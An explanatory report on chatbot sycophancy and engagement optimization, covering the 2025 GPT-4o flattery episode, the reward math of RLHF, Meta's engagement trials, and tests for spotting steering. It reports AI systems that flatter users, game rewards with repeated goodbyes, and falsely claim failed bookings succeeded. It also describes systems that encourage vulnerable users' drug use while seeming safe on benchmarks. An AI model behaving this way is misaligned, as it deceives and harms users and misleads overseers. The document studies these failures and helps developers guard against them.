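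A lower sycophancy score could also mean that the flattery has become harder to spot. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that an instruction not to be sycophantic might instead teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, raises the same worry about GPT-5's training, while accepting that subtler flattery was a large improvement in the short term. The fall in sycophancy measured on real traffic doesn't rule this out, because OpenAI's scoring method counts only the sycophancy it can detect.

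It is harder to check whether the launch rule changed. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, within a week of releasing it, after automated monitoring detected more content flags. Because that version had already been released, its withdrawal doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a launch. A launch that testers had stopped wouldn't appear in the release notes, so only someone with access to the company's internal decisions could confirm that the rule works. The notes have improved unevenly. A June 2025 update to the voice feature came with a list of known limitations, but most of the 2026 notes on changes of tone have none.

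User approval also remains part of the loop. GPT-5 includes a router that decides which model answers a question, and OpenAI continuously trains it on signals such as when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In March 2026, OpenAI released an update to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrases invite another message, so selection for engagement could favour them, but OpenAI didn't explain where they came from.

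OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction heavily could help, because that measure would count regret that a thumbs-up misses. But it could also hurt, because a longer horizon can reward changing the user, as it did with Maria and the burger chain. If OpenAI measured satisfaction by whether people keep using ChatGPT, a model that made them dependent would score well.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

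On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, and most users lost access to the older model. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from those first days. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model.

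OpenAI announced the final withdrawal of GPT-4o in January 2026, and the protests grew. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the hosts of a live podcast with Altman received thousands of messages about the model during the show. OpenAI retired it from regular use in ChatGPT on 13 February. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent.

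The protesters were a small and unusually committed group. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, averaging about ten posts each, and those Lai studied came from only 381. When OpenAI (2026) explained why it was retiring GPT-4o, it wrote that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because free users could no longer choose it.

This small group still influenced later models. OpenAI wrote that the group's feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Users' demands can therefore affect what the company builds even when no training algorithm turns them into a reward. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen without the model aiming for it, because versions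 that people grow more attached to are harder to retire and tend to last longer. In this case, GPT-4o gained only about six more months.

Some people protested because they had built their work around GPT-4o, and others because they found its replacement worse, so the protests weren't only a symptom of dependence. The posts can't show how much of the attachment came from the model's flattery, or whether GPT-4o changed what its users wanted from a chatbot.

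### A quality failure or selection for approval

The update may well have been an ordinary quality failure. OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy, some of its testers noticed a problem, and the company reversed the update within days of public complaints. Faults that appear only when several changes are combined are common in software.

An ordinary fault usually makes a product do worse on its maker's tests, but this one seems to have helped the update pass. If OpenAI had repeated the process without measuring sycophancy, it would probably have favoured flattery again. The quick correction also depended on the flattery being blatant. A milder version might have won the same A/B test without provoking complaints, and GG, which was reportedly sycophantic too, stayed in use.

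The launch decision is therefore better described as selection for approval, since OpenAI writes that it launched the update because test users responded well. The evidence about training is weaker because OpenAI doesn't report a comparison between the April model and one trained without the thumbs-up reward. Its explanation remains an informed judgement, though controlled experiments elsewhere have tested whether training on user feedback can have this effect.

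Neither finding establishes steering. Flattery can raise ratings without changing users, because it pleases them as they already are. HH's extra daily visits would be a result of steering if they came from users who had grown attached to it or dependent on it. OpenAI could check its logs to see whether HH testers kept returning more often than the comparison group after both were back on the same model. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

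## What language models learn from user reactions

OpenAI partly blamed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 on a reward computed from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People rate only a small share of a chat assistant's answers, so developers can't train on the ratings alone. They train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how people would react to any answer, and then train the assistant to give answers that this model scores highly.

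### From a rating to a reward

Many reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks one. Developers commonly assume that the chance of the person picking answer A over answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's reward − A's reward))

Training adjusts the rewards until these chances match the recorded choices. Suppose Maria asks a chat assistant about her plan to open a noodle bar, which looks profitable only because she forgot the rent. One answer agrees that the plan is profitable, and the other mentions the rent. If 60% of people prefer the agreeing answer, its reward ends up about 0.41 higher than the other answer's (the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 40).

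Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the smaller the penalty, the greater the pressure to raise the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to this trade-off, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to

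old probability × e^(pressure × reward)

("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If the starting model agrees with Maria 20% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Pressure | Chance of agreeing with Maria |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The people giving feedback split 60 to 40, but under enough pressure the assistant almost always takes the majority's side.

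Real answers vary more than this, since agreement can be charming or clumsy. With this variation, sycophancy rises if the average of e^(pressure × reward) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. Under light pressure, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards. Under heavy pressure, the few answers with the highest rewards largely determine the average, so sycophancy rises if agreement is over-represented among them.

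The direction of the effect can therefore change as the optimization pressure grows. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N selection, in which the system writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose 70% of the assistant's answers mention the rent, 25% agree clumsily and 5% agree charmingly. The reward model ranks charming agreement first, answers that mention the rent second and clumsy agreement last. With two answers, agreement wins if at least one is charming (9.75% of the time) or both are clumsy (6.25%), so the share of selected answers that agree falls from 30% to 16%. With sixteen answers, at least one is charming 56% of the time, so that share rises to 56%. A developer who tested selection with only two answers would conclude that this reward model makes the assistant more honest.

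The size of the change also depends on the starting model. If the model almost never agrees with false claims, training has little agreement to amplify. Real training algorithms only approximate the formula, but Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards often favoured agreement and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they tested. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level. Applying the penalty presumably requires software that recognizes when a user is wrong, which is hard to build for a question like Maria's.

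None of this is steering, because a fixed reward model scores the answers without waiting to see what Maria does next.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta has published two accounts of training on real users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji, which people attach to only about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's answers. The team trained a reward model on a million answers, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether an answer would receive one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test.

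| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million answers (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received 28% more hearts, and its tone became noticeably more cheerful. It also learned to say goodbye before conversations were over, sometimes several times in a row, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. Both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

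This is fairly harmless reward gaming, and a system that had learned to make people use it more would be unlikely to keep saying goodbye. But the trial also shows that a rare signal can have broad effects. The 28% gain amounts to 280 extra hearts per million answers, yet the new tone and the loss of helpfulness also affected answers that nobody rated. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where an answer can easily be warm without being useful.

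Han and colleagues found that the reward model could predict the results of A/B tests. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. They suggest using the model, together with other checks, to block releases that users would like less. Its scores could also help a company find the most flattering candidate before any user sees it.

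Meta openly optimized its other system for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, Meta ran seven-day A/B tests on eight of the versions. The tests measured breadth, which is how regularly people use the characters, and depth, which is how much active users use them. Seven of the eight raised both, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

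Depth rose by 10.6% when the team trained on conversations with the latest model instead of older ones. It fell by 2.9% in the live test of version 12, which had been optimized too hard for the reward. The reward model trained on user traffic rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning that the model is exploiting errors in the reward.

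Nie and colleagues also decided against training directly on predicted thumbs-up, because users often skip the rating when the model asks a clarifying question and tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. Instead, they used the predictions only to help rank candidate answers, then trained the next model to imitate the best ones. This weakens the influence of the ratings but doesn't remove it, and the A/B tests then select for engagement again. The share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the fifteen versions. A positive tone isn't the same as flattery, which is not among the main response measures they list, although preachiness and emoji use are.

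### Simulated users and the vulnerable 2%

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to test whether a chatbot would learn to encourage someone's drug use to get a good rating, which neither Meta trial could ethically test. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations and trained the chatbot to produce more answers like those in the best-rated conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated ones. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training.

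| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for something harmful, such as violence or drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
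| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals their opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful answers appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy and politics settings, they exploited wishes and opinions that users already had, as the flattering ChatGPT update may have done. The advice setting comes closer to steering, because the chatbot gains by changing what the user does. A simulated user who tries the harmful thing has a good experience and then rates the rest of the conversation more highly. After failing to book a ticket, the chatbot also gains by talking the user out of the trip, because the user then no longer wants the ticket. These are among the few experiments in which a language model learned to steer users, although Williams and colleagues call the advice set-up unrealistic.

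In those runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Most real people wouldn't, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a small share of "gameable" users, whose background text suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also learn to identify gameable users from background text that didn't mention gullibility.

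The other 98% of users offer no protection when a chatbot can personalize its responses. Suppose encouraging drug use earns 1 point from a gameable user and loses 1 point with anyone else. A chatbot that treats everyone alike would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points for encouragement, so training would teach it not to encourage drug use. If it can tell users apart, it can encourage only the gameable 2% and earn the point without losing any with the rest. A tester who samples conversations at random will rarely see one with a targeted user.

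The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but it sometimes led to subtler harmful behaviour. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to discourage the trip instead. The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples improved these scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer.

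Asking the chatbot to reason in writing before it answered didn't help either. It still gave the harmful advice almost every time, and its reasoning usually claimed that the advice was for the user's own good. The researchers had not trained it on written reasoning, so this way of justifying the advice carried over from the answers that training had rewarded.

The larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. But the researchers chose how the users would react and included a cue to which ones were vulnerable, so the results show that training can produce harmful behavior, not how often real users would reward it. Training the models to plan over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two.

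Later work has tested parts of this with real people. Meta's heart-reaction trial confirms that a chatbot can game real users' reactions, but Han and colleagues broke down the results by type of conversation, so we can't tell from them whether some users got worse advice than others. Williams and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people checking their factual answers and code. The models had no personal profiles of these people to exploit, so the study is evidence of deception but not of targeting.

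### Competing for an audience

Approval can also come from a crowd that chooses between messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. An audience of twenty simulated people, each with a short biography, compared the messages in pairs. El and Zou then trained each model on the majority's choices and, in one variant, also on the audience's written thoughts.

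The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training, for the variant that used the written thoughts.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist language in election messages | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
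| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, a 188.6% increase that is the paper's most striking number. In the same test, disinformation in Llama's posts fell by 28.9%. Still, problems increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons across both training methods, although the models had instructions to stay truthful.

The models may not have won over the audience through dishonesty. With the simpler training method, Qwen's share of wins in the sales task rose by only 0.08 percentage points, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of further training. The improvement in persuasion seems to carry over to people. When participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, they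 chose the one written after training 520 times out of 925 (56.2%). The simulated people don't remember earlier messages or change their minds over time, so the study doesn't capture feedback through changes in the audience.

### Are preferences to blame?

These experiments all add a reward for approval and observe what happens. They don't show how much of the sycophancy in ordinary chat assistants comes from such rewards. Assistants are usually trained in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it is rewarded for answers that people or other models prefer. Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training.

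*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) checked this in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had released a copy from every training stage. Three tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it spares the user's feelings when giving advice. After instruction tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lower in the other five.

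One of the larger increases came, unexpectedly, from a training stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems, and uses no human preferences. OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training, which preceded this stage, and 93.5% of the time in its final version.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how strongly each answer in three collections of human preferences agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers acted as users, the preferred answer agreed with the user more strongly than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less strongly in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment,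 a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable because the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, the gap grew to 23.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In Community Alignment, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, meaning that annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to ratings from an assistant's own users, so its result is the most worrying for companies that train on thumbs-up ratings.

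The two papers don't conflict, because one measures how models behave after each training stage and the other measures what the preference data reward. Both conclude that a general human taste for flattery explains less than many researchers assume. Their findings are harder to reconcile with the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe. Leaving out ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, almost the same split as in Maria's example. Strong enough pressure could turn that preference into a large change in behaviour. The developers of the three open models may have applied less pressure, or the models may have had little room to change. SmolLM3 already echoed users' opinions 91.8% of the time after instruction tuning.

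Neither paper tests a loop in which a company trains on reactions from its own users, so neither rules out that thumbs-up ratings contributed to the ChatGPT episode. The training stages can also be hard to separate. At Meta, Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs-up ratings to help choose examples for instruction tuning, so a test that compared stages would attribute the influence of those predictions to instruction tuning rather than preference training.

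Developers can also make a model too agreeable without collecting human ratings, by having a language model grade its answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote some grading instructions that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, and others that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the instructions emphasized these values than when they played them down. The researchers had chosen the values because they seemed likely to cause the problem. Emphasizing randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

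### Loops without retraining

A chat assistant can adapt to one person without any change to its parameters. It rereads the conversation before each answer, and many assistants also keep a memory profile, a short summary of stored information about the user. If Maria mentions in March that she is opening a noodle bar, the assistant may advise her in April as if the plan were settled, and her replies to that advice are then added to the record.

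Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied how context from real conversations affects sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States asked a chatbot their everyday questions, an average of about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without material from those two weeks. They had adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so they counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person asking was at fault in any way.

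| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with memory profile (points) | Change with full conversation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that developers can avoid the problem. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more sycophantic after unrelated conversations that another model had written, so some of the increase had nothing to do with the user.

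The models' explanations of policy issues also shifted toward the user's political views, but only when the models could infer those views. In those cases, students rated the explanations as closer to their own views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller average effect in a larger test of 14 models with invented users. Placing a matching profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented person also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. So personal conversation seems to make many models more agreeable, even when it contains nothing useful about the person asking.

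Repetition within a conversation can amplify a habit too. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so using them could not raise the score, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the language model copying the style of earlier turns. An assistant that praised Maria's first idea may copy that enthusiasm when she asks about her second.

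Memory and copying are forms of drift, since neither involves a search for a higher score. In 2024, Pan and colleagues described loops that do involve such a search, in which a model revises its outputs after seeing how much engagement they received. If Maria has an assistant write daily posts for the noodle bar and shows it the number of likes each time, it can compare the posts and, if an insult to the burger chain did well, write a sharper one the next day. The assistant is then an optimizer during use, without any retraining. It is also agent-like, because it would write different posts if politeness attracted more likes.

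### Whether people prefer agreement

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected from AI. But people's choices during conversations don't favor truthfulness as clearly.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often. In experiments with 2,405 people, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and repair the relationship. Its 2025 preprint reports that participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again for similar questions. A company that selected model versions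 by user ratings or return visits would therefore risk making its model more sycophantic, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

Not all users prefer a sycophantic chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Just over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. If the finding in the paper's title holds, flattery could also increase return visits by making friends and family seem like harder work. That would be steering, because the extra visits would come from a change in what the user wants.

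These studies fill a gap in earlier research. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measured sycophancy and found no study that measured how people perceive it. Many figures on sycophancy still depend on another language model's judgement. Jain and colleagues, for example, used an automated judge that matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

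### Better-informed and later feedback

One remedy, helping people notice flattery before they rate an answer, may be difficult because participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective, according to Stanford University (2026). The models rarely said outright that users were right, and usually expressed approval in neutral, academic language. An assistant can also favour the user's view through its choice of arguments. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) analysed about 10,000 conversations on 30 decisions and found that 62% of the considerations an ordinary chatbot raised supported the option the user already leaned towards. Each argument may be true, so a user who checks them one by one may not find a mistake.

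Letting people compare chatbots doesn't solve the problem either, since the 500 participants had tried all three styles before choosing. Changing who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge looks more promising. The Community Alignment annotators showed almost no general preference for agreement, but they differed from Chatbot Arena's voters in several ways, and the data don't show which difference mattered.

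Waiting longer for feedback would help when users later discover the deception on their own. If a chatbot falsely claims to have booked a ticket, the traveller will find out at the airport and rate it poorly. But if the chatbot hides a failure of the booking tool by talking the traveller out of the trip, the traveller may never find out, so even a rating given a year later might not reflect the deception.

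Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained on later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. The user could ask the assistant to carry out tasks, think through a problem with them or act as a coach who challenges them, and could always overrule it. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes are hard to train on. If Maria's noodle bar closes after a year and 300 conversations, the company may never find out, and if it does, it can't easily tell which answer caused the closure.

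As with recommenders, a longer horizon can also reward an assistant for changing the user. An assistant could reduce Maria's regret by warning her about the rent before she signs the lease, or by persuading her after the restaurant fails that it was worth the money. Her answer to a survey about regret might be the same in both cases.

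## Tests that tell steering from good advice

Developers can learn more from their own system than from a survey about regret, because they can see the score, rerun the training and decide who gets which version. This access lets them run six tests, the easiest of which can be done on a whiteboard.

### Draw the paths to the score

A causal influence diagram shows a decision, the things it affects and the score, with an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues use these diagrams to look for an "instrumental control incentive", which is a reason to influence something because doing so raises the score. They prove that a diagram with one decision allows this incentive for a given thing exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to the score.

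For Maria's restaurant app, the developers list everything a suggestion can change and everything the score counts. They might find these paths:

- suggestion → tonight's booking → score
- suggestion → Maria's habits → later bookings → score

The path through Maria's habits makes steering possible, but whether the diagram contains that path depends on which score it shows. If the training reward covers only one evening, no arrow leads from her habits to that reward. The release process needs its own diagram. If that process compares versions on four weeks of return visits, an arrow does lead from her habits to the score.

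If there is no such path, optimizing the score creates no incentive to change Maria's habits, though the app may still change them as a side effect. If there is one, the incentive may still be tiny, and the diagram can't show its size because it contains no quantities. Everitt and colleagues add that developers must already know what causes what, and that diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time, which is a problem when the system is in a feedback loop.

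A diagram that shows no path through users' opinions can also be wrong. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing that path by rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on the data used to train the model. Developers commonly train such models on past users' clicks. If recommendations had already changed those users, the model has learned the results of that change, and content that changes people can still earn a higher predicted score. Everitt and colleagues recommend a model that predicts how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own, which avoids the problem but requires different data.

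Dividing a system into parts can also hide a path. In actor-critic, a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues show that a diagram that treats the critic as the only decision-maker contains no incentive to influence the world, because the critic is scored only on accuracy. The actor and critic together do have that incentive. A company could make the same mistake if one team builds the reward model and another trains the assistant, so someone should diagram the whole loop.

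### Change the payoff and rerun the loop

A path in a diagram shows only that steering could raise a system's score. To test whether the system responds to that incentive, developers can apply the criterion for agency that Kenton and colleagues propose. They would change how the system's outputs affect the score and see whether its behaviour adapts.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse learns to go right. If someone then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to notice, it learns to go left. The change has to last, because a mouse that learns only from earlier trials can't respond to a single switch. A test of the restaurant app must also run long enough for training and selection to respond.

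The developers can't rewire real diners, so they build two copies of a simulated town. In both, people who eat at chains grow fonder of chains. In one copy, they also start opening the app more regularly, which raises the score. In the other, their tastes change just as much but their use of the app doesn't. Everything else is the same, including the starting model, which puts five chains in Maria's top twenty. The developers then run twenty rounds of retraining, testing and release in each town. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

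| What the developers test | Chains in the top 20 if the habit raises the score | Chains in the top 20 if it doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished model, frozen | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Retraining from the start, without selection | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Retraining and selection from the start | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Retraining adds one chain in each town, which is drift. Selection adds three more only in the town where the habit is rewarded, which is steering. The frozen model from that town shows nine chains wherever the developers deploy it, because a fixed formula can't respond to a new reward. Testing only that model would therefore miss the steering. Rerunning the training without the release process would also miss it, because the steering came from the outer loop.

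Testing a frozen model is still worthwhile for a chat assistant that can adapt during use, such as one that revises its posts based on the likes they get.

A good adviser also adapts, so a positive result is harder to interpret. If a new bus route brings more people to the noodle bar, a good ranking will move it up. The developers should therefore change only the link between users' habits and the score, while keeping the quality of the restaurants fixed. Even then, an app that introduced people to Ethiopian food they came to love would fail the test if their enthusiasm raised the app's score.

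To interpret a negative result, developers can plant an obvious incentive, as Krueger and colleagues did in their unit tests. If the process misses that one too, its failure to find a subtler one proves little.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more basic objection. The criterion relies on "mechanism" variables, which represent the rules connecting one thing to another, but Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Whether a causal model contains an agent can therefore depend on whether it is drawn with these variables. The paper also calls the method theoretical rather than practical, and proposes measuring how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal. The objection gives a company good reason to write down, before it sees any results, which link it will change.

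### Hold some users back for months

Testing on real people avoids having to guess how simulated people would behave. A company can keep a random group of users, called a holdout, on a model frozen in January while everyone else gets the retrained versions. The difference between the groups shows the effect of months of updates.

To count as steering, an effect has to last. In Weng and colleagues' simulation of Boston, the share of unvisited restaurants levelled off within weeks when the recommender was trained once, but kept growing for three years when it was retrained weekly.

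A real holdout mixes this effect with others. A model frozen in January has no data on a restaurant that opened in March, so the retrained version may perform better just because its data is newer. The developers need to separate the effect of the new version's current advice from the changes it has already caused in its users.

Google developed a method for this while studying whether people learn to ignore search adverts. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe three steps:

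1. Give two random groups the same version, to check that they behave alike.
2. Give one group the new version for a long time, usually about three months.
3. Give both groups the same version again and compare them.

Any difference in the last step should come from what the groups experienced earlier, because the software is now the same.

Waiting until the end is frustrating, so Google added another group that also gets the new version. Its members change every day and come from a large pool of people who otherwise use the old version. On any given day, this group and the long-term group both use the new version, but only the long-term group has a history with it.

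Suppose the restaurant app gets 20 bookings a day per 1,000 people on the old version, 22 among that day's newcomers to the new version and 26 among people who have used the new version for two months. The new version's immediate appeal adds two bookings, and the changes in its users add four. The company could apply its release rule once to the newcomers' scores and once to the long-term users' scores. If a new version beats the old one only among long-term users, it does so because of how it changed them. The company can therefore approximate the agency test on live users with little extra effort, though only for one round of selection.

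A lasting change in users can also be a good sign. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people became more or less willing to click on adverts depending on the quality of those they had already seen or clicked. Users were learning whether the adverts were worth their attention. Google used these studies to justify roughly halving the number of adverts on its mobile search pages over two years, with good results for the business. The same method would pick up a compulsive habit as well as earned trust.

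It can also make learning by the software look like learning by the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a large Chinese short-video platform that tried to get users to go to bed. For a week in 2022, the platform boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some sleep. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped for each user once one of these videos appeared in their feed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

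Under Google's method, this would look like a change in the users. Luo and colleagues argue instead that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. When those users responded to the reminders, the recommender learned that they liked such videos and kept recommending more. Both groups were back on the standard system, but their feeds now drew on different histories. A company could rule out this explanation by using profiles saved before the test to serve both groups in the last step.

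Early results can also mislead. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft test in which a special page told users about changes to an application. Page views fell by 3.11% in the first week, but by the end of the third week the difference was no longer significant. Other effects take much longer to develop. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, where changing the number of adverts could have more than twice as large an effect after a year as after two months.

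### Test whole towns when users affect one another

A holdout is reliable only if one person's version doesn't affect anyone else. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where this condition failed badly. Netflix had limited the data rate of its video streams to relieve busy networks, and this worked when applied widely. But in an A/B test, the limited streams had 5% lower throughput and 5% longer delays than the unlimited ones. The unlimited streams shared the network, so they benefited from the capacity the limited ones freed.

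In the restaurant app, the same problem can make a useless version look excellent. Suppose a town has 1,000 users and 100 good tables on a Friday, which always fill up. A new version persuades people to book Friday's table on Monday. In an A/B test with 500 users in each group, its users get 70 of the tables and the others get 30, so the booking rates are 14% and 6%. The company then gives the new version to all users. The next Friday, 100 of the 1,000 get a table, as before, but now everyone has to plan dinner on Monday. The new version did better in the test because its users took tables from the other group.

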